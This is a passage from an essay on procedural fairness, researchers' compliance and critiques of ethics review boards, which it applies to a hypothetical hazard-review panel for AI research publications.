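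These studies dealt with courts, legislatures and a government raid, so applying them to AI researchers is an inference. A researcher may believe she has a duty to publish openly because secrecy lets a few companies control a technology that will affect everyone. If the panel withholds her paper, she may post it anyway under her own name. A colleague may believe that advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people and that he has a duty to prevent it. If the panel approves a paper he considers dangerous, he may leak its deliberations or campaign against it. A longer hearing probably wouldn't satisfy either of them, and a decision that satisfied one would often outrage the other.

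Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008), in *Morality and justice*, added that whether an authority reaches the result people consider morally correct affects how legitimate they think it is afterwards. So one decision that researchers consider morally wrong could lose the panel support that it had built up over many courteous ones. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), a law review article on criminal justice, concluded that a system that has to choose between moral credibility and legitimacy should put moral credibility first. For a panel, this would mean caring most about reaching decisions that researchers find morally defensible. That advice is sensible up to a point, but researchers disagree with one another, and the panel's decisions also affect people who aren't researchers, such as the business owner who might lose his files.

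How often the problem would arise depends on how many researchers have true moral mandates. Many who like to share code may regard it only as good practice, and they would presumably respond to procedure as people ordinarily do. A panel can also take some hope from the criminal-case experiment, because most hazard decisions resemble the case in which guilt was unclear, since nobody knows exactly what a criminal will do with a paper. But if the student can show that an earlier paper already contains her settings, she is like the observer who knows that the defendant is innocent, and she will think the cuts unfair whatever the procedure.

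MacCoun also questioned the theory itself. Litigants respond strongly to fair procedure even though they care about getting the right verdict in their own cases, and he found it hard to believe that people care more than that about abstract values.

He also described evidence that procedure matters less when people don't identify with the group the authority represents. In a survey of union members from various ethnic groups, those who thought a supervisor's procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decisions. The exception was people who identified strongly with a minority and weakly with American society. If the relational theory is right, they had less reason to care about their standing with the supervisor. An independent programmer who wants the respect of other open-source developers may care just as little what a conference panel thinks of him.

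### Hearings that change nothing

A hearing can also do harm. The psychologist Robert Folger described a frustration effect, in which people who speak up and see nothing change become more resentful than if nobody had asked them. Suppose a company's researcher objects to four decisions in a row, each time at a meeting where the reviewers take notes and thank him, and none of the decisions changes. By the fourth meeting he may see the invitation as an insult and resent it in addition to the decisions themselves.

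Folger's broader theory, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, suggests why. People resent a result when they can easily imagine a better one and nothing in the procedure justifies the one they got. At a hearing, the researcher has to describe the better result in detail. If the panel then replies without addressing his argument, he can clearly picture what he could have had but doesn't know why he didn't get it.

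Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996) acknowledged in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* that the evidence on voice is mixed. In the voice experiment, speaking still helped even after the experimenter had told the students that his decision was final. But he asked them only once and raised no false hopes. Frustration seems more likely when a panel repeatedly invites arguments and implies that they might succeed. Other people's opinions may add to it. MacCoun cited work by Folger and others showing that people's sense of justice depends partly on what others think of the decision, so a researcher whose whole field tells him that the panel was wrong will find it harder to accept the outcome.

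Hearings can cause delays even when people welcome them. New Jersey introduced quick, informal arbitration for car accident claims in the 1980s to speed up its courts. MacCoun reported that cases took longer instead, because people who would have settled privately chose a hearing, and the share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. The litigants' most common reason was that they wanted to tell their side of the story. Authors facing hazard review might be just as keen to have a hearing, and a panel with many papers and few reviewers would then take longer to decide all of them.

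### Acceptance that a panel hasn't earned

MacCoun worried more about fair procedures that win acceptance for bad decisions than about ones that fail to win acceptance. If people value respect and a hearing for their own sake, an authority can easily provide both without changing a bad decision. He described a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but one feared that his client would refuse because she wanted a judge to hear her. The judge dressed as if for a trial, brought her into an otherwise empty courtroom and listened as she gave her account from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement.

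The woman's consent is not evidence that the terms were good or that she valued the chance to speak, though both may be true. The psychologists who ran the voice experiment saw the same danger in their results. If people feel more fairly treated after giving their opinions, even when the experimenter admits that those opinions can't matter, an authority that hides this should win them over even more easily.

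MacCoun proposed comparing what a procedure leads people to believe with how the authority actually decides. Two hazard panels might each hear 100 authors, 80 of whom say afterwards that they accept the decision. One panel wrote its decisions before the hearings and changed none of them. The other changed fifteen and can name the fact or argument that persuaded it in each case. The panels would score equally on a satisfaction survey, but only the second let authors influence its decisions, as a hearing implies they can.

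Two signs that a panel has earned acceptance are that authors would still accept its decision after seeing its full reasoning and its members' conflicts of interest, and that support drops when it decides badly, even if it breaks the news kindly. These are better signs than the number of decisions it changes, which isn't enough by itself because the panel might give way to famous authors or might have been right the first time.

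A panel could also become popular by approving nearly everything. The researchers it reviews would be content, but the risk would fall on people who had never heard of the panel. So someone independent would also have to check whether the panel's decisions reduce the danger to outsiders enough to justify the burden they place on research.

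## Do scientists who feel unfairly treated break more rules?

Two large American surveys asked scientists how fairly their workplaces treated them and which rules they had broken. In both, scientists who felt unfairly treated admitted to more misbehaviour. Studies of employees in general found the same pattern, with a correlation of about −0.2 between perceived fairness and misbehaviour. The surveys don't show whether the unfairness caused the misbehaviour, and most of what the scientists admitted to had little to do with evading a review.

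### Two surveys by the same group

People who study misconduct in science used to concentrate on individual wrongdoers. According to *Initial Results from the Survey of Organizational Research Climates*, a study of research in the US veterans' health system, they now pay more attention to the places where scientists work. Brian Martinson and his colleagues, who ran both surveys, take this second approach.

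In the autumn of 2002, they surveyed 7,760 scientists with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Of these, 3,600 had recently won their first main research grant, and 4,160 were postdoctoral researchers, who have a doctorate but are still training. The response rate was 47%. These details come from two collections of conference abstracts from the US Office of Research Integrity, ORI (2004) and ORI (2006).

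The scientists reported on their own conduct over the previous three years. Only 4% admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. But 38% of the grant holders and 28% of the postdocs admitted to conduct that a panel of university compliance officers considered very serious, and about half of each group admitted to carelessness that could compromise their research. *Ain't Misbehavin'?*, Agres's short news item on a related paper, reported that half of more than 3,000 NIH-funded scientists had failed to follow the rules of their grants.

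In *Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors*, Martinson, Anderson and colleagues (2006) compared how fairly scientists felt they were treated with how much misbehaviour they reported. Those who saw more distributive injustice reported more misbehaviour, as did those who saw more procedural injustice. The 2002 questionnaire asked about effort and rewards, control over one's work, support from others and alienation from science. A postdoc with long hours, low pay and little prospect of a permanent job could therefore feel the kind of injustice the study measured without ever dealing with a review board.

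Martinson and his colleagues also expected unfairness to matter more to scientists whose identity it threatened. This fits the relational theory, because a postdoc who isn't yet sure of belonging in science would presumably be more vulnerable than a professor. The prediction is about how strongly people react to unfairness, not how often they break rules overall, so it is consistent with the finding that fewer postdocs than grant holders admitted to serious misbehaviour. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the group made social identity one of the questions for its next project, so it had probably not settled the matter.

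For the second survey, reported in *The Importance of Organizational Justice in Ensuring Research Integrity*, Martinson, Crain and colleagues (2010) posted questionnaires to 5,000 faculty members in 2006 and 2007. They chose the faculty at random from biomedical and social science departments at 50 leading US research universities. They considered fair treatment by regulatory bodies as well as by departments and universities, which brings this study closer to hazard review. Faculty who thought their workplace fair reported more good conduct, which the researchers called "ideal" behaviour, and less misbehaviour than those who felt unfairly treated.

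The 2010 study also measured overcommitment, roughly an inability to disengage from work. Overcommitted faculty had more negative feelings, and the combination of overcommitment and a sense of unfair treatment was associated with more misbehaviour. If the same is true of hazard review, a student who has given up her weekends for a year to finish one paper may be more likely to evade a panel that seems unfair than a colleague who is working on several.

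### Which came first?

The 2002 survey can't show whether unfair treatment leads scientists to break rules, because it asked about misbehaviour over the previous three years, which had already happened when they answered the questions about their work. Suppose a postdoc who left awkward results out of a paper says that her department is unfair. Unfair treatment may have made her care less about the rules. But she may instead have come to think the department unfair after leaving out the results, because a senior colleague questioned the paper or because believing that the department cheats her makes her feel less guilty about cheating it.

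Some evidence suggests that scientists judge themselves kindly. In one analysis of the 2002 survey, which ORI included in its 2006 abstracts, they admitted to falling short of scientific ideals but thought their colleagues fell further short. *Measuring the Prevalence*, a survey of psychologists, asked those who admitted to any of ten questionable practices whether they thought their actions were defensible. This kind of question can reveal who has an excuse, but not whether they thought of it before or after breaking the rule.

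Personality could also explain both the misbehaviour and the sense of unfairness. In a study from the 2006 abstracts, Alison Antes and colleagues gave 102 first-year doctoral students a test of ethical decisions in research. The more cynical students made worse decisions, and their decisions more often had retaliatory or deceptive motives. Cynics will probably also rate their department as unfair, however it treats them. Competitiveness might work in a similar way. In the 2002 survey, scientists who scored highest on competing with others in their field and on protecting their findings to ensure priority were more likely to report questionable behaviour.

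Both surveys also asked each scientist to report their own treatment and conduct. Scientists who want to look good may deny misbehaviour, claim ideal behaviour and speak well of their university, while blunter colleagues may admit misbehaviour and complain about how they are treated. This difference alone could produce the whole pattern in the 2010 study, including the result on ideal behaviour.

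More than half of the scientists in the first survey did not reply, which could make feeling unfairly treated seem linked to rule-breaking even if it isn't. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 scientists feel unfairly treated and 500 don't, and that 150 in each group have broken a serious rule. If 70% of the rule-breakers who feel unfairly treated reply, because they want to explain themselves, and 40% of everyone else does, the survey will receive 445 replies. Of those who reply, 43% of the scientists who feel unfairly treated and 30% of the others will admit to breaking a rule, although the true figure is 30% in both groups. But rule-breakers who feel unfairly treated might just as easily be the least likely to reply, and then the survey would understate the link.

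A third of the 2,155 psychologists who responded to *Measuring the Prevalence* did not finish the questionnaire. Following up can raise response rates. Jill Rosenbaum and Charles Lidz, whose work is also in the 2006 abstracts, surveyed 1,250 doctors, nurses and other research staff about compliance with the rules of clinical trials. They contacted people repeatedly by post, email and telephone, and 75% replied. The physician-only group had the lowest response rate, at 57%.

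Later surveys have improved on some of this. Brooker and Allum, in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analysed an international survey with a model that separates the characteristics of researchers, such as career stage and commitment to scientific norms, from those of their institutions. But some of the information about institutions still comes from the same researchers' opinions of their research culture, and such opinions depend partly on a person's position. *Perceptions of research integrity climate differ between academic ranks and disciplinary fields*, a survey of academics in Amsterdam, found that these opinions varied with rank and field.

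It is still reasonable to think that unfair treatment contributes to misconduct, mainly because Greenberg's pay-cut experiment found more theft where managers explained the cut poorly. The surveys of scientists are consistent with this but add little evidence that unfair treatment causes misconduct.

### Can an ethics board encourage deceit?

The research ethicist Patricia Keith-Spiegel feared that overzealous ethics boards could drive research underground. In *The IRB paradox* (2005), she and the psychologist Gerald Koocher argued that such boards can make investigators feel unjustly treated, and that some investigators will then deceive the board, usually without being caught. Making a board stricter could therefore leave participants less safe. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher thought boards would get more cooperation by treating investigators fairly and without bias.

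The theory comes from research on other kinds of organisation. For ethics boards themselves, Keith-Spiegel and Koocher had mostly anecdotes. In *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), a trade newsletter article, Koocher said that they had posted more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires to federally funded investigators and to psychologists. Between 400 and 600 people replied, and some telephoned to tell their stories. Keith-Spiegel gave further examples in *Over regulating can put subjects at risk*. Several of them have a fairly close parallel in hazard review:

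| What an investigator reportedly did | What an AI researcher might do |
|---|---|
| Collected data as ordinary coursework, then asked the board for permission to use existing data | Release the code as a routine software update, then tell the panel that it is already public |
| Bored the board with elaborate detail and left out what it might object to | Submit a sixty-page form that omits the cheaper variant |
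| Never applied for approval | Post the paper online without submitting it for review |
| Began collecting data before the board had approved the study | Share the method with other laboratories while the panel is still deciding |

A hazard panel could detect some of these violations more easily than an ethics board, because code and papers posted online are public, while what happens in a classroom usually isn't. But the panel would find it just as hard as the board to notice when a researcher leaves something off a form.

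The anecdotes don't show how common evasion is, and they give only the investigator's side. One investigator lost two appeals, then submitted a paper with made-up data and claimed to have followed the board's requirements. He felt mistreated, but investigators also get angry when a board rightly stops a harmful study. Testing whether unfair boards cause deceit would also require counting deceptions by investigators who think their board is fair.

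Koocher's experience shows that arguing openly with a review board can work. He wanted to ask seriously ill teenagers whether they worried about dying, and a physician on the board objected. Koocher and his colleagues pointed out that other researchers had already asked hundreds of young people the same question with no reported ill effects, and the board let the study go ahead. An investigator who expects a board to respond to evidence has less reason to deceive it.

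Keith-Spiegel suspected that the more extreme evasions were less likely in biomedical research, where the risk to participants may be greater. Most of her examples came from the social and behavioural sciences, but this is partly because that is her field. If she is right, a hazard panel should expect more evasion from researchers who think the danger is imaginary than from those who agree it is real but dislike the panel's solution.

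### Sympathy for a deceiver

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher also planned a better test. According to Grantome, social and behavioural scientists were to read a vignette about an investigator who behaves dishonestly after a board's decision. The board would act justly in some versions and unjustly in others. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher predicted that readers of the unjust versions would sympathise more with the investigator and rate his misconduct as less serious. This design avoids the surveys' main weakness, because the experimenters control how fair the board is and the readers are not excusing their own conduct.

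Keith-Spiegel wrote in *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* that readers were much more sympathetic to the investigator when they thought the board had treated him unfairly, but they still disagreed with what he did. This supports the first prediction but doesn't settle the second, since readers could disapprove of the misconduct and still think it less serious because of the unfair treatment.

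She gave no numbers, and the study does not seem to have been published separately. Grantome lists only *The IRB paradox* as a product of the grant. But its list may be incomplete, because it also omits the pair's 2006 survey of what researchers want from a board, which looks like another of their three planned studies.

Sympathy for someone who evades a review may make evasion easier. If the student's co-authors think the hazard panel treated her badly, they may say nothing when she posts the full settings a few months later, even if they wouldn't have posted them themselves.

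### From misconduct in general to hiding a method

The two Martinson surveys mostly measured how workplace fairness relates to misconduct in general, but a hazard panel needs to know whether its own unfairness leads authors to evade it. A scientist who fabricates data because he feels underpaid is doing something quite different from a student who hides a dangerous method from a panel. The 2010 finding on ideal behaviour may be the most useful part, because the panel needs authors to go beyond avoiding misconduct and volunteer information, as when the student brings up her cheaper variant without being asked.

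The university offices that patent and license scientists' inventions offer a closer parallel. *Organizational and Psychological Issues in the Commercialization of Research* (2024) argues that a scientist who thinks such an office unfair may not disclose an invention to it, or may commercialise the invention outside the university. Like a hazard panel, the office can't act on something nobody has reported to it. But a scientist may also bypass the office to make more money, just as the student might hide the variant simply to get a head start on her next paper.

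Fear of losing a discovery to a rival seems to affect what scientists disclose. In the 2004 abstracts from ORI, Melissa Anderson and Sarah Bunton reported on two national surveys, one of faculty and one of graduate students and postdocs. Scientists whom a rival had beaten to publication were no less willing in principle to share information, but they shared less in practice. So a panel that asks authors whether they would disclose everything will probably get overly optimistic answers. A credible promise to keep unpublished methods confidential might also encourage disclosure more than courtesy does.

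Some researchers will break review rules because they don't know them. In the survey *Researchers on research integrity*, 32% of American respondents and 41% of European respondents didn't know whether their institution had a written policy on research integrity. A conference that finds an unreviewed paper online should therefore check whether the author knew about the review before concluding that they resent it.

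Fair treatment can reduce the wish to evade a review, but it doesn't remove the opportunity. Kenneth Pimple and Douglas Adams argued in the 2006 abstracts that misconduct requires both propensity, including a sense of self-justification, and opportunity, such as a lack of oversight. They suggested, among other things, having junior researchers work in pairs. The student would find it harder to leave the cheaper variant off the form if a labmate also knew about it and had to sign. But this would work only if the labmate were willing to object, and Keith-Spiegel's result suggests that an unfair panel might lose the labmate's support as well.

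## Why have scientists complained about ethics boards for decades, and are they right?

Social scientists have distrusted ethics boards since they were first proposed in the 1960s. In 1966 the sociologist Gresham Sykes reported fears that boards would apply the rules too strictly, judge fields they didn't understand, be used by professors in feuds with colleagues, or approve research without scrutiny. The historian Zachary Schrag (2011), who quotes Sykes in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, finds that researchers have made much the same complaints ever since. The complaints may have lasted because the boards have a real fault, or only because researchers dislike having their work checked.

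### From medical scandals to oral history

Governments began to require ethics review because of abuses in medicine. In the 1960s Henry Beecher, a doctor, documented dozens of unethical medical studies. In the early 1970s Americans learned about the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. According to Schrag, medical and psychological researchers helped design the review system that followed, but scholars in the other social sciences and the humanities did not.

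Social scientists' work came under ethics review partly because the US rules define research so broadly, as any systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". That definition covers a survey of voters as well as a drug trial. In *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research*, Barke (2005) pointed out that a person who answers a sociologist's question is a human subject, but may not be one if a journalist or a historian asks the same question.

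Supporters of wider review also cited the scandal over *Tearoom Trade* (1970), in which the sociologist Laud Humphreys described sex between men in public places. He had posed as a participant while he watched, and used the men's licence plates to help identify them. AAUP's *Regulated Research*, a review of Schrag's book on the history of the boards, notes that supporters of review often used this case and that Schrag rejected their conclusion.

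In the 1990s the US government took harsh action against several universities over their handling of research on people, and universities responded by tightening controls in every discipline. By 2007, when the law review article *Regulating Creativity* appeared, ethics boards were reviewing a wide range of social science and some work in the humanities. A historian who wanted to record an old person's memories might need permission from a board with no historian on it. Schrag mentions a board chair, a professor of nutrition, who saw no ethical difference between interviewing an adult and building a DNA database.

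### How more review could mean less protection

C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois made the best-known argument about mission creep, first in a white paper and then in *Science* in 2006. They supported ethics review but thought it protected people less well because it covered too much.

1. The rules are vague about what counts as research and as harm, so a board can't easily say that a project is none of its business.
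2. Boards fear punishment. Regulators may suspend all of a university's federally funded research over a breach, Barke notes, even if nobody was badly hurt. Nobody punishes a board for reviewing too much.
3. Boards therefore concentrate on paperwork, because an inspector can check whether a form is complete much more easily than whether the members thought carefully about a hard case.
4. Researchers who see a board correcting the wording of a harmless questionnaire stop believing that the process has much to do with ethics, and lose respect for it.
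5. Participants end up less safe, because the board has less time for dangerous studies and researchers are less open with it.

Some of these complaints are well supported. Spellecy and May (2012) report in *More Than Cheating* that a 1996 US government study found that boards spent most of their time on consent forms. The philosopher Sissela Bok had already warned in 1978 that real abuses could go unnoticed amid so much paperwork.

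The last step is the least certain, because boards don't have to divide their time equally among projects. If a board with 40 hours of meetings a year did so for 400 projects, each would get six minutes, and dropping 300 harmless ones would raise this to 24. But Barke reports that some boards approve 90% of proposals through exemptions or a quicker procedure and discuss fewer than 5% in detail. At these boards, harmless projects still take up staff and chair time, but little of the full committee's. Also, no one has shown that participants suffered more harm as the boards' remit grew.

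Five years after the white paper, Esther Thorson of the Missouri School of Journalism said in the trade article *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* that she had worked out a solution with her own board. But she still called the national situation for journalism educators "a fairly horrendous problem".

### The case against prior approval

Schrag went further than Gunsalus and doubted that social science and the humanities should need a board's approval at all. In one of his comic cases, Irena Grugulis wanted to watch how people learned their jobs at a computer games company. Her board at first demanded written consent from about 250 employees, every delivery person, and any waitress who served her while she was out with an informant. In a more serious case, Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers to learn about terrorism, but his board held that prisoners can't freely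 consent. Medical researchers have similar stories. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a board that worried a study with cotton swabs might give people AIDS, though the scientist explained that skin contact can't transmit it.

Horror stories about boards get published because they are unusual, so they can't show how often boards behave this way. Schrag's argument about principles doesn't depend on how common they are. Boards adopted medicine's duty to do no harm to the people under study, but some good social research rightly harms people. Huw Beynon observed a Ford factory without permission and saw managers demand that production continue beside a worker's corpse. An account of this would harm Ford, but that is no reason to suppress it. A hazard panel could make the same mistake with the student who broke the safeguards if it counted embarrassment to the model's developer as a harm of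 her paper.

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made the broadest attack in his book *The Censor's Hand* (2015). He told Inside Higher Ed that the whole system was misconceived. In his view, boards answer to nobody, have no clear rules, needn't explain their decisions, and review more research than they have the time or expertise to judge. He also argued that their incentives lead even sensible and well-meaning members to refuse or restrict too much. A board has little to fear from refusing a study, because researchers can't risk offending it, but it may face lawsuits, federal penalties and bad publicity if it approves a study and something goes wrong.

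The same incentives would affect a hazard panel at least as strongly. Newspapers may name the panel if a criminal uses a paper it approved, but nobody will trace the damage back to the panel if it withholds a paper and a defender never learns of a weakness.

Schneider would abolish prior approval and punish researchers who do wrong, much as the law treats doctors and journalists. Punishment is less useful against misuse, because the person who does the damage is a stranger whom the police may never find. The researcher may have broken no law, and punishing her would not undo the release of code that thousands of people have copied.

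As one alternative, Schrag, a leading critic of ethics boards, suggested that much ethics review might take place just before publication, since field researchers can't predict what they will find. An outside reader could then pick out passages that would harm an identifiable person. He described an anthropologist whose book on an Irish village hinted at incestuous feelings between brothers and sisters who lived together. The villagers were still angry twenty years later, and she wished she could take back the words, which an outside reader might have stopped her from publishing. Schrag's suggestion is quite close to hazard review, though it would protect the people in the study and not outsiders.

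In *Research Censorship on Campus*, the bioethicist George Annas found Schneider's case "simultaneously over-the-top and compelling". Blattman, who also does research on people, agreed with much of it on his blog but thought Schneider went much too far in denying that there is good evidence boards protect anyone. He also admitted that he had hesitated to post Schneider's criticisms for fear of offending the authorities.

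### Harm that nobody sees

Defenders of the boards can reply that the complaints come from the people who fill in the forms and wait for the answers, and that participants whom a board has saved from a bad study never learn of it, so they don't write in its defense.

This is a fair warning against counting complaints, but it doesn't show that boards prevent harm. In 2008 Jeffrey Botkin, who sat on a US government advisory committee on research with people, said he saw no widespread serious abuses under the oversight system and judged it a success. Schrag compared this reasoning, as applied to social science, to crediting a rock with keeping tigers out of an American town. Nobody had shown that social scientists were regularly hurting people before the boards existed. Stuart Plattner, who handled oversight of research with people at the US National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, never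 learned of anyone harmed by taking part in anthropological research.

A single board could hardly tell from its own experience who is right. Barke cites a 1998 report on 491 boards that did about 284,000 reviews in one year, or roughly 580 each. Suppose, for simplicity, that each review was of a different study and that one study in 5,000 would seriously hurt somebody if nobody checked it. An average board would see such a study about once in nine years, and its members might all have changed by then. But the 491 boards together would see about 57 a year, so a national count could reveal a good deal. The bioethicist Christine Grady acknowledged in 2010 that nobody in the United States systematically collected data on the harm that research did, or even knew how many people took part.

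Critics have the same difficulty, because no one can observe the benefits of research that never took place. Schrag wondered whether Atran's interviews might have helped prevent a bombing and saved dozens or hundreds of lives. That possibility is no easier to verify than a defender's claim that a board prevented an injury.

Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* discussed Schneider's argument alongside the 2004 death of Dan Markingson, a patient in a drug study. His death is a reminder that research can put people in grave danger, but a board had approved the study, so the case is poor evidence that approval keeps people safe.

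Schrag argued that defenders of ethics boards should have to prove their case, because boards coerce researchers and have a long record of obstructing legitimate work. Even a reply to him, *Social science and ethics review* (2012), agreed that evidence of benefit was lacking. In *Response to Schrag*, Jennings (2012) separated whether boards are justified in principle from how well they work, and argued that reducing wrongs to participants justifies them. People can be wronged without being injured. Some of the men whom Humphreys watched may never have known that he had identified them, in which case they could not have complained about it. Olivier (2002), in *Ethics Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects*, accepted many of the complaints about boards but still wanted outside review, because no investigator can be wholly objective about his own work.

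### What boards cost and what they change

There is more evidence about the burden, though it is uneven. Boards reject few proposals outright, but one study that Barke cites found that they approve fewer than 20% as submitted. According to Spellecy and May, the changes boards most often require are small ones to the wording of consent forms.

L. L. Wynn asked ethnographers, who study people by living or working among them, about the changes boards had wanted. Schrag reports that only 8% thought the changes would protect participants, while 32% thought they would harm them. If nobody gave both answers, about 60% presumably thought the changes made little difference to participants. These ethnographers were judging interference with their own work, so they may have been too harsh. But unlike the boards, they knew the people they were studying.

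Schneider says that dealing with boards can take up 15% of the budget of a study at several sites. The figure comes from researchers' accounts of their own studies, and single-site studies should spend less on review because they deal with only one board. Researchers also complain about long waits, and the studies that Abbott and Grady reviewed in 2011 confirm that some boards take much longer than others. Those differences don't show how much of the waiting is needless. A three-month delay might prevent an injury in a drug trial but achieve nothing in a survey about television. Settling this would require comparing similar projects with and without review, and following what happened to the participants as well as to the researchers.

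The complaints about burden therefore seem largely justified for low-risk research. The stronger claim that boards protect nobody is unproven, and it is least plausible in medicine, where research subjects were in fact abused.

### The revised Common Rule

The US government accepted part of the criticism. In 2011 it proposed reforming the Common Rule, the research regulations that many federal agencies share, and said that over-regulating social research might distract boards from studies that threaten people. Schrag (2014) blamed the slow progress of the reform partly on the number of agencies that had to agree, and quoted an official who counted seventeen.

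The government issued the revised rule in 2017, and institutions generally had to comply from 2019. It made several changes that critics had wanted:

- Oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship no longer count as research under the rule when they focus directly on the particular people whom the information is about.
- Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour are mostly exempt if the records don't identify anyone, or if disclosing the answers couldn't reasonably damage the person. When answers are both identifiable and sensitive, a board may check only the protection of privacy and confidentiality.
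- Brief, harmless behavioural experiments with adults who agree in advance are exempt under similar conditions. The student's test on thirty volunteers might well qualify.
- Most low-risk studies no longer need a fresh review every year.

Complaints have continued. *Science Is the Thing* (2025) still describes surveys, focus groups and interviews as subject to a board's approval. In *Social research is being stymied by excessive ethical oversight*, Hammersley (2023) wrote that rules designed for medicine were distorting or preventing projects that posed no risk. However, he was writing partly about Britain, where the American reform doesn't apply.

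An exemption in the regulations may change little in practice if a university requires somebody to confirm it first. The older rule also had exemptions, and in 2010 Jerry Menikoff, head of the federal office that oversees the boards, pointed out that using them would free time for riskier research. Nobody appears to have counted complaints before and after the revision, so we can't say whether they fell. A count might mislead anyway, because historians who no longer need permission have no reason to complain, while sociologists who still need it may complain as much as before. Records of how long ordinary surveys waited for approval in 2017 and 2020 would be more informative.

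### When many people disobey

Ryan Spellecy and Thomas May, who have both served on ethics boards, wrote about researchers who go beyond complaining. Some leave out facts or lie. Others practise "IRB shopping", submitting a study to one board after another until one approves it. Spellecy and May asked whether this cheating might point to a defect in the boards' normative legitimacy, meaning their actual right to decide, rather than a need to police researchers more closely.

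Part of their argument is hard to dispute. A rule can't fairly bind people who have no way of finding out what it requires, or who would have to break another rule to follow it, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Spellecy and May took this from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who treated such failures as a "pathology" of a legal system. As they read him, rules must cover general classes of cases, because nobody can keep track of a separate instruction for every situation, but they must also be definite enough for people to tell what to do.

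Scientists thought the research regulations were too rigid in some places and too vague in others. A study that enrols prisoners has to fit one of four categories, and the board has to include a prisoners' representative. Some of these studies also need approval from the US health secretary. For adults who can't fully understand a decision to take part, the rules require "additional safeguards" without saying which ones or defining the group, so a researcher has to guess what her board will want.

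An AI hazard panel could easily make either mistake. If it forbids "anything that materially assists an attacker", the student can't tell whether her settings are covered. If it lists forty banned techniques, the list may be out of date by the next conference.

Spellecy and May also drew on a more controversial idea, that a system's legitimacy depends on whether people accept it, and that compliance is evidence of acceptance. They describe cheating as widespread but give no rate. One of their sources is "Scientists Behaving Badly", the 2005 article in which Martinson and colleagues first reported their survey of NIH-funded scientists. In the survey, 0.3% admitted to ignoring major requirements for research on people, and 7.6% to getting round minor ones. The true rates among scientists who study people are probably higher, since some respondents presumably don't do such research and others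 won't have confessed, but the reported rates are far from mass disobedience. Spellecy and May also cite a news report that the US Food and Drug Administration decided not to regulate IRB shopping because it seemed uncommon.

Even mass disobedience doesn't by itself show that an authority has no right to set rules. Most drivers on an empty road may exceed the speed limit, but the government can still be entitled to set one. What the disobedience shows depends on why people disobey. Suppose 40 of 100 authors leave the cost of an attack off a hazard panel's form. They may not have understood that "relevant resources" meant money, or they may have hoped to keep a cheap method from their rivals. The panel could rewrite the question with an example and see whether fewer authors leave the cost out. If only ten then do, the form's wording caused most of the omissions.

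But a bad form is a reason to rewrite the form, and the panel could still be entitled to stop a dangerous paper unless most of its rules were equally obscure or it refused to correct them. Hart doesn't supply the missing step either. He was mainly describing what must be true for a legal system to exist, including that people generally obey it, and he treated whether its laws deserve obedience as a separate question.

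The argument also leaves out the people the rules protect. Researchers' refusal to comply does not show that the participants, or the business owner who could lose his files, reject the rules.

Spellecy and May said that they did not condone cheating or think that bad rules justified all of it. Their case is a persuasive reason to look for faults in the rules before blaming researchers, but it doesn't establish that the boards have lost their right to decide.

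### Presuming that a submission is adequate

Spellecy and May's main remedy was to change how boards see their job. A board that exists only to protect participants will lean towards refusal, because a study that never takes place can't hurt anyone. They wanted boards to help researchers do ethical research and to start from a "presumption of adequacy", under which a submission would stand unless the board gave a reason why it had to change. A board could still replace a sentence that participants would misunderstand, but not a clear sentence just because it preferred different wording. They expected such reforms to reduce cheating considerably, though they had no trial to support this.

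The presumption would improve the panel's dealings with the student because the panel would have to explain why her settings needed to be removed. It is riskier when the panel lacks facts, because she would have an incentive to leave the cheaper variant off the form to give the panel fewer reasons to object. The presumption would therefore have to start only after she had answered specific questions about cost, skill and other versions of the method.

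An ethics board can correct a confusing consent form it has approved before the next participant signs, but a hazard review panel can't take back released models. The panel could reasonably presume that a researcher's text and conclusions are fit to publish, and still ask her to show who needs the working code.

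## What do researchers say they want from a review board?

We can learn what researchers resent from their complaints about ethics boards, but not what kind of board they would welcome. For *What Scientists Want from Their Research Ethics Committee* (2006), Patricia Keith-Spiegel, Gerald Koocher and Barbara Tabachnick conducted a national survey of 886 experienced American scientists. The scientists rated 45 descriptions of a board from 1 (not important) to 7 (absolutely essential).

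*Performance of IRBs in China* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the five highest and five lowest scores. The table uses the questionnaire's own themes, as set out in *Cross-cultural validation of the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which reports the questionnaire's translation into Chinese.

| Description of the board | Mean score | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews proposals promptly | 6.43 | Procedural justice |
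| Members keep personal biases out of their work | 6.17 | Absence of bias |
| Upholds participants' rights while helping research go ahead | 6.10 | Sensitivity to science |
| Doesn't suppress research to avoid criticism | 6.08 | Sensitivity to science |
| Members know the procedures and national policy | 6.01 | Competence |
| Offers advice while researchers are planning a study | 4.30 | Outreach |
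| Has a diverse membership | 4.07 | Composition |
| Offers to teach researchers about national policy | 4.03 | Outreach |
| Suggests edits to documents | 3.20 | Outreach |
| Has more than one member from the public | 2.68 | Composition |

*Over regulating can put subjects at risk* reports Keith-Spiegel as saying that qualities of organisational justice topped the list, while protecting participants came only seventh. The first claim depends largely on whether speed counts as justice. The questionnaire puts it under procedural justice, but it isn't among Leventhal's six rules, and a slow board can be fair. Without speed, only the item on bias clearly concerns justice, though the item on suppressing research arguably does too, since a board that suppresses research is deciding for improper reasons. Nothing in the top five is about respect or explanation. The scientists seem to have wanted a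 quick, impartial and competent board that didn't get in the way of good work, and it is hard to say that they put fairness above the rest.

Protecting participants may have ranked seventh partly because the questionnaire asks how important each item is for the researcher "to do your best work". A scientist may care a great deal about her participants and still think that the board's commitment to protecting them does little to help her work.

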